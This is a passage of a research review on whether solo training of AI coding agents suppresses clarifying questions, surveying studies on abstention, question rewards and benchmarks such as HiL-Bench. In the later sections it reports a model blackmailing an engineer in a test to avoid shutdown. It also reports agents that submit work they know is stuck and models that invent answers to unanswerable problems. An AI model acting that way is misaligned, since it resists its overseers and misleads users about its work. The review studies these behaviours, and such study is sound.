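The habit of answering regardless therefore seems fairly shallow, at least in small models and short problems. Training on solvable tasks appears to affect how the model responds to missing information more than whether it detects it. GPT-4.1's behavior looked much the same in OpenAI's sample run on a vague bug report.

A shallow habit supports the decoupling claim, because a developer could correct it with little training and without giving up much benchmark skill. But developers may not correct it, and the correction may not last. If ten updates can teach a model to abstain, a long run of RLVR on solvable tasks might well undo that. The order of training could therefore matter a great deal. In Tülu 3, RLVR came last and removed some of the abstention that the earlier stages had added.

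### Declining a math problem and asking a user

These experiments are limited evidence about agents, because abstaining from a math problem differs from asking a user a question. Abstaining ends the task, but an agent that asks can use the answer to finish it. How much a question helps also depends on how good it is, so asking takes a skill that saying "I don't know" does not.

The scoring often treats asking and abstaining as the same, or rewards only abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues count a request for the dog's weight and a bare "I don't know" alike, so a model could abstain more by their measure while asking less. Shi and colleagues count only the exact words "I don't know." A model that asked for the missing number would have failed their test and received no reward in their training to reduce overconfidence, even on the unanswerable problems.

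*Abstain-R1* (2026) gives the model a base reward for abstaining and an additional one if it then correctly explains what is missing or wrong. The explanation is close to a clarifying question, but nobody replies to it, so the model never practices using an answer.

Detecting a gap is also harder for a coding agent. The payphone problem is two sentences long and contains everything the model could know about it. An agent with an incomplete bug report may have to search thousands of files before it can tell whether the missing fact is somewhere in the code. Most models in *Ambig-SWE* were poor at telling complete issues from incomplete ones, so Li and Gu's finding that models can still detect missing information after training may not apply to software work.

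### Agents before and after post-training

One comparison used SWE-bench itself, so its results don't have to be extrapolated from math to software. In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran base models, which have had no post-training, on SWE-bench Verified. Base models only continue text and don't reliably follow an agent's instructions, so the team began each run with three steps from an instruction-tuned model's attempt and let the base model continue.

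They then compared two base models with their post-trained versions. Post-training raised the share of tasks solved from 34% to 49% for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and from 38% to 74% for MiMo-V2.5. The share of runs in which the agent explicitly submitted its work rose from 21% to 52% for Qwen and from 27% to 89% for MiMo. Runs that ended with no change to the code fell from 23% to 13% for Qwen and from 35% to 2% for MiMo.

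Post-trained agents thus finish what they start much more often, as one would expect if post-training rewards finished work. But Qin and colleagues warn that the two groups ran under different protocols, and they present the comparison as descriptive, not as an estimate of the effect of post-training. In the base models' runs, for example, the harness rejected a first attempt to submit without any edits and prompted the model to change at least one file. The post-trained models used an ordinary agent harness. The team also didn't count questions, so the fall in empty submissions could mean that agents became less willing to stop when something was missing, or only that they became better at fixing bugs.

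Another of their results makes base models less useful as a baseline for measuring the effect of post-training. The team followed one of its own models through pretraining, the first phase, in which a model learns to predict text. In the third stage of pretraining, the developers added records resembling agents' work and increased the length of text the model could take in. The share of SWE-bench tasks it solved rose from 10% to 27%. If other developers do the same, a base model may already have learned to work alone before post-training, and comparing it with its post-trained version would miss that part of the effect.

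### Preference data as an earlier cause

Chat models already asked too few questions before agent benchmarks had much influence. In the second half of 2023, when SWE-bench first appeared, *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) tested how well models establish what the other person means. The team took 300 conversations between people in which one person was giving emotional support, teaching English or asking for a donation to charity. A model wrote its own version of each of that person's turns, given the conversation up to that point. The team then counted clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgments such as "I see."

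The models' turns were 77.5% less likely than the people's to contain any of these. GPT-3.5 asked no clarifying questions in the emotional support conversations, where people asked one in about 3% of turns. In the English lessons, it asked one in 0.6% of turns, compared with 3.8% for the teachers.

Shaikh and colleagues suspected preference training and tested it on Mistral 7B, an open model. Supervised fine-tuning made no clear difference. As training with DPO, a preference training method, went on, the model's choice of when to clarify, follow up or acknowledge matched people's choices less and less. Follow-up questions became less common, but clarifying questions went from 0.5% of turns to 0.9%, a difference well within the margin of error. In a separate set of Llama models that had learned from human feedback, the three behaviors became less common on average, by 7% after another preference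 training method and by 12% after DPO.

A possible reason is that questions appeared less often in the preferred responses (13.8%) than in the rejected ones (18.4%) in the preference data used for Mistral. That dataset is synthetic, so it is only indirect evidence about human raters.

Raters usually compare two replies without seeing what would happen next, so a complete answer that assumes too much can look better than a question that would have led to the right answer. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) speculate that this is why models rarely ask. They instead let a simulated user reply to each question and then judge the final answer, with ties going to the direct answer.

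The test used factual questions, many of them ambiguous. Three models that always asked a question learned which questions to prefer, either from a reward model trained on ordinary single-reply ratings or from the outcomes of simulated conversations. Final answers scored about four to six points higher on a 100-point scale when the models learned from outcomes. When models could choose between asking and answering, training on outcomes raised Llama 2's ask rate from 12% to 56%, and raised Llama 3's and Gemma's by less. Llama 2 was still poor at judging when to ask. Its choices matched human labels of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for asking at random at the same rate.

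The experiment shows that rating whole conversations can increase asking. It doesn't show that rating single replies had reduced it, because none of the models that could choose whether to ask were trained on single-reply ratings. Tülu 3's results are also evidence against a simple version of the explanation, since its abstention mostly improved during preference training. The effect of preference training probably depends largely on what the preference data contain.

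Even so, the 2023 results rule out agent benchmarks as the original cause of under-asking. They don't rule out other tests without a user, such as the exam questions and math problems developers were already using to measure chat models. The preference explanation also resembles the coupling claim in one respect, because a rater who sees a single reply judges a question before anyone has answered it, as does a program that runs hidden tests.

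If preference training had already made questions rare, later training without a user may have reduced them only slightly. By the earlier incentive argument, the pressure against asking is weak in a model that seldom asks. Agent training might then mainly have kept models from asking more often again, an effect that would not show up in a before-and-after comparison.

### Ask rates before and after software training

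No published study appears to have trained a model on SWE-bench-style tasks without a user and measured how often it asked users questions before and after training. The studies that do include questions when training software agents reward useful ones. For example, in *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a separate model whose only job is to ask for missing information.

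Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, came closest to making the missing measurement. They used reinforcement learning to train Seed-OSS-36B, an open model, to find the functions in a code repository that a fix would need to change. Before training, the model asked at least one question on about half of the tasks with vague requests. This made it a promising starting point for a test of coupling, because the rate had plenty of room to fall.

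In one version of the training, the agent had a simulated user who answered questions, but the reward depended only on whether the agent found the right functions. Sun and colleagues report that the quality of its interaction gradually declined during training, with its score for considerate interaction with the user falling from 43.7 to 42.5. An agent loses credit on this score if it asks questions that the user can't easily answer, and also if it gets a vague task wrong without asking, so the score doesn't measure how often the agent asks. When the team instead rewarded correct results and respect for the user's preferences, but still not good questions, the agent asked more and more questions that were hard for the user to answer.

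Judging an agent mainly by its results therefore doesn't necessarily make it stop asking, if someone answers its questions. This fits the incentive argument and suggests that the absence of a user matters more than the lack of a specific reward for asking.

Sun and colleagues also trained two versions without a user, one on precise requests and one on vague ones. These versions bear most directly on the coupling claim, but the team compared how accurately they found the functions, not how often they would ask. Giving both versions a user after training and counting their questions would be a large part of a direct test.

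## Training experiments that reward asking

The decoupling claim holds only if developers can train a model to ask without making it worse at its tasks. Small models needed only a little corrective training to learn to abstain, though it sometimes modestly reduced their accuracy. Asking is harder to teach, because a question helps only if somebody can answer it and the answer changes what the agent does.

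### A reward for finding what is missing

Trinh and colleagues built HiL-Bench from ordinary software tasks and tasks that require writing an SQL database query. They altered each task to contain three to five blockers, which are gaps or contradictions that the agent cannot resolve without outside information. In one SQL task, for example, the agent must count "quick pit stops" without a definition of "quick." An agent usually encounters a blocker only after it has started work. It can then ask a simulated user a question. The simulated user returns a stored answer if the question matches a blocker and "irrelevant question" if it doesn't.

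The team measured blocker recall (*R*), the share of blockers that the agent resolves by asking, and question precision (*P*), the share of its questions that concern a real blocker. Their combined score, Ask-F1, is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is high only when both measures are high. An agent that needs 50 questions to resolve four of five blockers has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so its Ask-F1 is under 15%.

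Trinh and colleagues then used reinforcement learning on Qwen3 32B, an open model. They trained one version on 120 SQL tasks and another on 120 software tasks, and held out 30 tasks of each kind for testing. The model received 0.3 for each question that addressed a blocker and lost 0.1 for each question that was irrelevant or repeated an earlier one. At the end of each task, it also received a reward equal to the share of blockers it had found. It received nothing for solving the task. For example, if a task has four blockers and the model asks five questions, three about different blockers and two that are irrelevant, it receives 0.9 − 0.2 + 0.75 = 1.45.

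This reward encourages questions even when they are unlikely to help. With four blockers, each new hit adds 0.3 + 0.25 and each miss subtracts 0.1, so another question raises the expected reward whenever its chance of a hit is above roughly 15%. At that rate an agent would ask six or seven questions per hit on average, and few users would want to answer that many to settle one point.

| Test tasks | Ask-F1 before training | Ask-F1 after training on the same kind of task | Ask-F1 after training on the other kind | Tasks solved before | Tasks solved after training on the same kind |
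|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL | 18% | 46% | 30% | 11% | 24% |
| Software | 4% | 21% | 12% | 1% | 7% |

A task counts as solved here if any of three attempts succeeds. There are only 30 test tasks of each kind, so the gains amount to solving about four more SQL tasks and two more software tasks.

The model solved more tasks even though the reward did not depend on solving them. The team had kept only tasks that models almost never solved without asking, so finding more blockers was the main way to improve. Asking helps less in ordinary work, where an agent can often find the missing fact in the files or guess it.

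Trinh and colleagues conclude from the transfer between SQL and software tasks that the model learned to detect uncertainty it cannot resolve, not tricks specific to one kind of task. They may be right, but both kinds of task had the same question tool and the same style of planted gap, so a model that had learned only that tasks in this setting contain gaps and that using the tool earns reward would also have improved on both. Every training task contained gaps, so the model never practiced working without asking questions when a request was complete.

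*SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) also rewarded clarification rather than task success. The model earned rewards for the format of its output and for its question, which a second model rated. Success in simulated bookings, such as restaurant reservations, rose from 25.6% to 46.2%. *SpeakRL* generated its training conversations from the same collection it used for testing, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with that collection.

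### A separate model that asks the questions

In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) avoided the risk to coding skill by not retraining the coding agent. A separate eight-billion-parameter model reads an incomplete bug report and writes questions about it. A simulated user who has the full report answers them, and the coding agent then starts work with the incomplete report and the answers.

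Running the coding agent to score every set of questions would have been too expensive, so the team instead rewarded questions that were specific, asked for something not already in the report, could be answered from the full report, and targeted the kinds of information that matter most. To find out which kinds those were, the team had run the coding agent on 700 incomplete reports. Details of the error, such as the message or the place where the program crashed, seemed to matter most, although the ranking was statistically uncertain.

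The test used 250 incomplete versions of SWE-bench Verified issues.

| Who wrote the questions | Tasks solved | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| The trained question module | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody (agent had the full report) | 41.6% | 0 |

The missing information lowered the agent's score by 19.2 percentage points, and the trained module recovered 14.4 of them, or three quarters. With the module, the agent solved only three more of the 250 tasks than with GPT-5, so the reduction in questions is the more convincing result.

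One bug report described stray spaces in a PDF. GPT-5 asked about software versions, the build command, configuration files and the contents of an intermediate file. The trained module asked for things that most people who report a bug could supply: screenshots of the correct and incorrect output, an example that reproduced the problem, and the relevant versions.

Asking more doesn't help if users can't answer. When the team dropped the reward for answerable questions, the module still asked 2.5 questions per task, but the agent solved only 24.4% of tasks, barely more than with no questions. Even with all four rewards, only about 37% of the module's questions had an answer in the full report.

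This design keeps asking separate from coding, so the coding model's weights don't change and its skill can't fall. A product team could also put such a module in front of an agent that had never learned to ask. The drawback is that the module asks all its questions before the agent has opened a file. Most of Trinh and colleagues' blockers emerge later. In SQL tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of them when it could explore the database but only 11% from the task description alone.

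### When to ask and what to ask

A model can ask at the right time but still ask an unhelpful question. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) trained a model with separate rewards for when it asks and how useful its question is, then removed each reward to measure its effect. Their main test uses questions about companies' financial tables, and about 16% of the questions are ambiguous. In one case, the user asked for an operating loss carryforward (past losses that a company can set against later taxes), and the table listed figures for both 2018 and 2019. A model that had only been prompted to clarify asked for more context, and the simulated user repeated the request. The trained model asked which period the user meant and got the answer right.

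The usefulness reward compares two probabilities, both calculated by a frozen copy of the model:

log *P*(correct answer, given the user's reply) − log *P*(correct answer, without the reply)

If a reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 20% to 60%, the log probability rises by log 3, or about 1.1. A reply that only repeats the request gets a reward of roughly zero. Li and colleagues froze the scoring copy of the model because a model that scores its own questions changes the scale as it learns. Results were much worse when the model in training did the scoring.

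The timing reward adds 0.3 when the model asks about an ambiguous request. It subtracts 0.3 when the model fails to ask about an ambiguous request or asks about a clear one. Both rewards are added to a reward for the final answer, which measures how closely its words match the correct answer. The table shows results for a seven-billion-parameter model, with answer scores out of 100.

| Rewards used in training | Asks when the request is ambiguous | Asks when it is clear | Answer score after asking | Answer score overall |
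|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 9% | 4% | 65.7 | 68.3 |
| Answer and usefulness | 17% | 4% | 73.3 | 73.6 |
| Answer and timing | 76% | 17% | 70.0 | 74.4 |
| All three | 87% | 26% | 76.8 | 79.5 |

The first row bears directly on the coupling claim. It suggests that if solo training suppresses questions, adding a user to the training tasks may not be enough by itself to fix this. The model trained with a simulated user who could answer questions, and asking would have helped. But it was rewarded only for the final answer, and it ended up asking about only 9% of ambiguous requests. The model never asked at the start of reinforcement learning, so there were few questions for the reward to strengthen.

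The model in the last row asks questions on 87% of the ambiguous requests and 26% of the clear ones. Because clear requests far outnumber ambiguous ones in this data, about 60% of its questions go to users who had already been clear. These figures come from single training runs, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

In *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026) turned math problems into conversations between a student model and a teacher model that had the solution. The student earned a reward only if it solved the problem within four turns. It could ask the teacher for help, but here too it learned to do this only slowly.

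Before reinforcement learning, the team therefore trained the student to imitate conversations in which they had replaced some of its wrong attempts with questions. They had let the model see the solution while it wrote these questions, so that the questions would be informative. The student then kept asking throughout reinforcement learning. On a different test, in which a simulated user reveals a problem piece by piece, it was over five times more likely to ask a clarifying question than before training. This increase reflects the whole procedure, not just the imitation step.

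The incentive argument predicts this difficulty, because when a model almost never asks questions, there are almost none to reward during training. If training without a user has made questions very rare, a developer has to reintroduce them by training the model to imitate examples of asking or by rewarding questions directly.

### Stopping too soon

In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained a model to choose what to ask, but not how many questions to ask. They took detailed descriptions of images, hid between 1 and 15 details, and had Qwen3-8B recover them by questioning a simulated user. The reward was the share of hidden details in the model's final description. During training, the model had to ask one question per hidden detail, unless the simulated user lost patience first.

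With a patient user, the trained model recovered 78% of the hidden details, compared with 28% for the untrained one. When neither could ask, they recovered 14% and 15%, so better guessing doesn't explain the gain.

The team then let the model decide when to stop, allowing up to two questions per hidden detail. Two versions of the trained model, tested with patient and impatient users, asked between 0.5 and 4.8 fewer questions on average than when the number was fixed, and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points fewer details. The difference in recovery was no longer significant once the team accounted for the number of questions, so the models seem to have lost information by stopping early rather than by asking worse questions.

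Even so, they recovered far more than the untrained model, which rarely asked when it had the choice. The under-asking isn't very surprising, since the training never rewarded a decision about whether to continue. Li and colleagues found something similar: when they rewarded useful questions but not timing, the model asked no questions on most ambiguous requests. A developer who improves only the quality of questions may therefore get a model that asks good questions when required to, but otherwise guesses.

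### Putting a price on questions

In *Pareto-Dominant Clarification*, Rajput and Vogelstein (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on short programming problems with ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete descriptions. The reward was the share of hidden tests that the code passed. They controlled the number of questions directly by giving each training run a budget *d* for the average number per problem.

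The method penalizes each question by an amount λ, which it adjusts after each batch of attempts. If the model asked an average of *q* questions per problem and the budget is *d*, λ changes by 0.1(*q* − *d*), but never falls below zero. For example, with a budget of 0.5 and an average of 0.9, λ rises by 0.04. It keeps rising until the average falls to the budget. If the model stays under budget, λ eventually falls to zero.

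The untrained model asked 0.86 questions per problem and passed 69% of the tests. Training with a budget of 0.75 raised the pass rate to between 75% and 76% in two runs, with slightly fewer questions. With a budget of 0.5, the model asked about half as often as the untrained model, and its pass rates of 68% and 72% did not differ significantly from the untrained model's. With a budget of 1, the model from the better run asked as often as the untrained model and passed 78%. Budgets of 0 and 0.25 lowered the pass rate below the untrained model's.

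In this small setting, the ask rate halved in one comparison with little change in accuracy, and accuracy rose in another while the ask rate held steady. This is roughly what the decoupling claim would predict. The budget applied only during training, so the lower ask rates in testing came from the model rather than a rule in the harness.

But the training also seems to have improved the model's coding. On problems where the untrained model and the model with the 0.75 budget each asked one question, the trained model scored seven points higher. Rajput and Vogelstein can't tell how much of that gain came from better questions and how much from better code. Every problem description was defective, so the experiment also couldn't show whether the model would ask needless questions about a complete one.

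### What happens to task skill

Shi and colleagues' models lost some accuracy on solvable problems when they learned to abstain. The experiments that trained models to ask questions show no comparable loss, but few of them tested for one where it would be likely to appear.

Li and colleagues gave their trained model ordinary factual questions from two other tests and made it answer directly. It scored 56.2 and 25.9, compared with 54.0 and 25.1 for the original model. When allowed to ask, it did so on 6% and 9% of these questions. Cook and colleagues report that training in conversation raised the score on complete math problems from 92.0% to 94.1%, about as much as ordinary solo training (94.4%). The conversational training run didn't include the seeded questions, so it doesn't show the effect of seeding on this score.

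Cook and colleagues' solo-trained model is also slight evidence against coupling. Solo training didn't make the model worse at working with a user. Its score on math problems revealed piece by piece rose only slightly, from 62.7% to 63.7%, while training in conversation raised the score to 69.9%. However, the simulated user supplied the next piece at every turn whether or not the model asked, so a model could have stopped asking without losing much.

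None of these experiments tested models on long agent tasks, where skill matters most to developers. The natural check would be to train a coding agent to ask, then run it on fully specified tasks and count both the tasks it solves and the unnecessary questions it asks. Trinh and colleagues tested released models on fully specified versions of their tasks, but they report no such results for the model they trained.

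### Whether the habit survives later training

None of these teams taught a model to ask and then trained it for weeks on software tasks with no user, though a developer might. If the incentive argument is right, a model that has just been trained to ask is especially likely to start asking less during that later training, because it asks often. Tülu 3's abstention did decline when RLVR was the last training stage.

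The seeded questions in Cook and colleagues' experiment persisted through reinforcement learning, but a teacher was there to answer them, so the training rewarded asking.

Evidence about a different behavior is more encouraging. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced harmful actions in its Claude models. The tests place a model in a fictional dilemma where, for instance, it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic trained models on documents about its principles for Claude and on stories about AIs that behave well, and found that the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

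This is only loosely comparable to asking questions. Ordinary training tasks give a model little reason to learn blackmail, so later training may not have undone the improvement. But a guess about a missing requirement often earns full marks. Anthropic's reinforcement learning also includes environments that train for harmlessness, which may have helped maintain the improvement. The equivalent for asking would be to keep some tasks with a user in later training.

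### Whether it carries over to new products

Questioning skills learned with simulated users can carry over to real people. Pranav M R and colleagues had 76 participants recreate images with either the trained or the untrained assistant, across 456 rounds. The trained assistant produced closer matches, and its users answered an average of 2.8 questions per round, compared with 4.9 for the untrained one, although its questions were about 21 words longer. The assistant asked a question at every turn until the participant chose to stop, so the study tested the quality of its questions, not whether it would ask unprompted.

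A new product brings different users, and it may also have different tools, longer tasks, another way to reach the user, or instructions that discourage interruptions. Trinh and colleagues tested their model with the same harness and question tool it had trained with. The transfer they found between SQL and software is encouraging, but moving to an email assistant or an unfamiliar coding product would be a much larger change.

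Kutasov and colleagues found that the effects of such training can be narrow. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples, closely resembling their test, of an assistant declining to do harm. The rate of harmful actions fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the reasons for declining, it fell to about 3%. But training on cases like the test didn't reduce bad behavior in separate automated audits, which covered other situations.

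The team got better results by training the model on conversations quite unlike the test, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. This matched the improvement on the test with about one twenty-eighth of the data, and the model also did better in the audits. A comparable experiment on asking might train a model to advise people on when a contractor should check with a client, then test whether the model asks more often as a coding agent.

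When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all its harmlessness training consisted of chats in which the model had no tools. Kutasov and colleagues now think the lack of tools in training was largely responsible for the harmful actions, because training that was enough for chat didn't cover agents. Adding tool descriptions to the same chats substantially reduced those actions, even though the requests didn't call for any tools. If the same is true of asking, a model that learned to ask clarifying questions in chat may still guess when it is editing files.

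The comparison has limits because refusing to blackmail someone is a matter of values, and it may generalize differently from noticing that a bug report lacks a version number. Missing information is also common in everyday work, so developers can collect far more varied examples of it than of dilemmas about shutdown. But the warning about measurement still applies, because if a company trains on tasks built like HiL-Bench, a better HiL-Bench score becomes weaker evidence about how its agents behave elsewhere.

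### From possible to actual

These experiments rule out a strong version of the coupling claim, that skill at working alone necessarily comes at the expense of asking. Small and medium-sized models learned to ask more, or to ask better, in several kinds of task with no obvious loss of skill. A developer who can't retrain the main model can add a separate model for questions.

These experiments don't show that developers of leading models have succeeded in training them to ask. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask, but the outcome depends on how much of the training includes a user, whether the rewards cover the timing of questions as well as their usefulness, what training follows, and how closely the practice tasks resemble the product. The largest model in these experiments had 32 billion parameters and trained on 120 tasks of one kind. A leading developer has far more resources to teach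 asking, but also does far more training without a user, which might undo it.

The results also support part of the coupling claim. Fairly small rewards and penalties changed ask rates considerably, in some cases within a few hundred training steps. If developers can raise ask rates that easily, training that never rewards a question could plausibly lower them unintentionally.

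## Tests of released models with a simulated user

Developers can train small models to ask, but this doesn't show whether the models people use ask enough. To test that, researchers give released models tasks with missing information and a simulated user to consult. They record whether the agents ask, what they ask about and whether they finish the task.

### Asking with and without encouragement

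Vijayvargiya and colleagues ran six models from 2024 and 2025 on the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, under three conditions. In the full condition, the agent worked alone from the original issue. In the hidden condition, it worked alone from a summary by GPT-4o that left out many details, especially code snippets and error messages. In the interaction condition, it had the same summary but could consult the simulated user, which had also been told which files needed changes.

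The models didn't consult the simulated user unless the prompt explicitly told them to, so the team required them to do so in the interaction condition. Claude Sonnet 4 then solved about 62% of the issues, Qwen 3 Coder 55%, Claude Sonnet 3.5 40%, Claude Haiku 3.5 28%, DeepSeek-v2 7% and Llama 3.1 70B 5%. These figures combine results that the team reports separately for runs with and without file locations. Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate on the original issues, and Llama reached 54%.

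Those success rates are out of date because coding models have improved enormously since then. Many have also probably memorized parts of SWE-bench Verified, and Qwen 3 Coder sometimes filled in the missing details from memory even in the hidden condition. The team's second experiment is less dated because it measured when the models chose to ask. Each agent received either the original issue or the summary, chosen at random. A neutral prompt said that the agent could ask if anything was unclear, and a strong one said that asking was critical to success. The table shows how often each model asked.

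| Model | Neutral prompt, summary | Neutral prompt, original issue | Strong prompt, summary | Strong prompt, original issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 8% | 82% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% | 0% | 90% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% | 0% | 34% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 69% | 30% | 6% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 46% | 94% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Llama's high ask rate isn't a strength, because it asked just as often when nothing was missing. Only Sonnet 4 asked about most of the summaries and few of the original issues under both prompts. Qwen 3 Coder was about as good as Sonnet 4 on SWE-bench but never asked, even when the prompt called asking critical, so benchmark skill alone doesn't determine how often a model asks. Sonnet 4 was also a better coder than Sonnet 3.5, yet it asked more readily under the neutral prompt. If each improvement on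 benchmarks made models less likely to ask, one would expect it to have asked less readily.

The team counted only questions asked in the first three turns, so it missed those from agents that explored the code first and asked later. This may understate how often the Claude Sonnet models asked, because they tended to explore before asking.

Later models also rarely asked for information unless encouraged to. *Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026) replaced each of the same 500 issues with a short opening request and left the agent to find out the rest in conversation. It tested GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and two smaller open models. In OpenHands, an open-source harness, the agents had a tool for messaging the user but rarely used it to get information, and they solved 32.9% of the tasks on average. The interactive prompt from *Ambig-SWE* raised the average to 44.1%. King and Flanigan's own agent,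 which lists the details it needs and marks the missing ones as unknown, reached 46.9%. All three versions had the same tools, so the prompts account for the difference.

### Tasks that a guess cannot solve

HiL-Bench, which Trinh and colleagues released in April 2026, has 300 tasks, half in SQL and half in software, with a total of 1,131 blockers. About 42% of the blockers are missing facts, 36% are ambiguous requests and 22% are contradictions. One software task calls for a deprecation warning without specifying the version, the affected function call or the wording. It resembles the scikit-learn issue, except that the agent can ask about the missing details.

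Trinh and colleagues ran four leading models of the time in SWE-agent, a research harness. The models could ask the simulated user questions through a tool called `ask_human`. As in their training experiment, the researchers allowed three attempts per task and used the same measures to score the results.

| Model | Solved with full information | Solved with `ask_human` | Blocker recall | Question precision | Ask-F1 |
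|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SQL** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| **Software** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
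| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

The drop from the first column to the second is large, but these are not failure rates for ordinary work, because Trinh and colleagues selected the tasks. They kept a task only if their reference models solved it at most 5% of the time without the tool and at least one model came close to 90% when it had all the answers. In the incentive argument's terms, *p* is almost zero and *q* is high for these tasks.

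The agent must also resolve every blocker to solve a task. If a task has four blockers and the agent has a 61% chance of resolving each one, independently of the others, it will resolve all four in 14% of attempts. It has a 36% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts, which is close to Opus 4.6's result on SQL. An agent can therefore ask about most of what it needs and still have a low success rate on HiL-Bench.

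The two GPT models asked about few of the blockers, but more than half of their questions were relevant. Gemini found many more blockers on SQL but also asked many irrelevant questions. Opus 4.6 had the best Ask-F1 on SQL and the worst on software, where only about a quarter of its questions concerned a blocker. Every model resolved less than 40% of the software blockers. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models know so much about general programming practice that they fall back on common patterns. They suggest that gaps are easier to recognize in SQL tasks because those depend more on facts specific to one organization.

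The team also had a language model classify more than 3,600 failed attempts. The GPT models mostly acted on wrong beliefs and never noticed that information was missing, so having someone to ask made little difference. Opus 4.6 often did notice. In 45% of its failures that the classifier labeled "alignment" rather than tool use or logic, Opus acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. Li and Gu's small models behaved similarly when they noted a missing number and then invented an answer. If the classification is right, the GPT models mainly needed to get better at detecting gaps, while Opus needed to be more willing to act on the gaps it found.

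### Do better coders ask less?

In the HiL-Bench results, more skilled models tend to ask more, with skill measured by success on fully specified tasks and asking by blocker recall. The correlation between the two measures, calculated from the table, is about 0.94 on SQL and 0.72 on software. This is a rough check, but both the coupling claim and the common-cause claim predict the opposite, that models with high benchmark scores will ask less, at least when demand isn't held fixed.

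Four models are too few to support a conclusion, though. If skill and asking were unrelated, four models would still produce a correlation at least as strong as 0.94, in either direction, about 6% of the time, and one at least as strong as 0.72 about 28% of the time. That calculation treats the models as independent, but two of them come from OpenAI and probably share much of their training. The models are also very close in skill. With full information, the best model solves only seven more of the 150 SQL tasks than the worst.

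Testing more models of the same kind wouldn't entirely solve the problem, because blocker recall depends on a model's skill as well as its willingness to ask. A better coder may get further into the work and find more blockers to ask about. Recall could then rise with skill even if solo training had made the model less willing to ask about each blocker it noticed.

The two GPT models make a closer comparison, since they solved the same share of fully specified tasks, both in SQL and in software. GPT-5.3-Codex, which is specialized for coding agents, resolved fewer of the blockers by asking. The difference is in the direction expected from coupling, but on software it is only 3.5 percentage points. The models are also different versions and may differ in many parts of their training.

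King and Flanigan found that a better coding model isn't always better in conversation. In the ordinary OpenHands harness, GPT-5 solved 47.5% of their tasks and GPT-5-mini solved 34.3%. With the interactive prompt, GPT-5 solved 54.6% and GPT-5-mini solved 54.2%, as the smaller model made up most of the 13-point difference by getting information from the user. With King and Flanigan's own agent, GPT-5-mini did slightly better than GPT-5.

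To check whether the conversation mattered, King and Flanigan reran 50 tasks with their own agent, but had the harness reply to every message that the user was not available. GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 68% to 40%, and GPT-5's from 58% to 44%. GPT-5 seems to have depended less on the user, and also to have made poorer use of the user when one was available.

But GPT-5's failures didn't always come from asking too little. In one task, a simple fix that should have taken less than 15 minutes, GPT-5-mini asked two useful questions. GPT-5 sent a long list, and the user answered only two of them. GPT-5 didn't follow up on its question about how to handle improper inputs and wrote code that ignored them, when the user wanted an error. Coupling predicts too few questions, but here GPT-5, the stronger coder, asked too many.

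None of these comparisons can identify a cause, because released models differ in much besides their training without a user. Qwen 3 Coder may have asked no questions because it was trained at length on SWE-bench-style tasks, or because it was never trained to ask, and a test with a simulated user would give the same result either way. Such tests can measure how far each model falls short, and they can show that a model can be skilled without being reluctant to ask.

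### When the agent has to ask

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) requires the agent to ask questions, so it does not test whether the agent would choose to ask. Its 100 tasks are built from real jobs on the freelance platform Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The agent starts with an incomplete request for new software and interviews a simulated client for as many rounds as it chooses. Its instructions tell it to clarify critical details, such as how the client will run the program. After ending the interview, it has to build the software without further access to the client.

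The team then runs the agent twice from the same point. In one run it writes the software, which has to pass every acceptance test. In the other it answers questions about what the client wants, and a second model grades the answers. The runs are separate so that the questions can't reveal a requirement before the agent writes its code.

GPT-6 Astra completed the most tasks, at 67%, followed by Claude Opus 5 at 63% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 60%. The weakest of the nine models, GLM-5.3 Flash, completed 39%. GPT-6 Astra may have had some advantage because the team also used it to identify the requirements and help write the tests.

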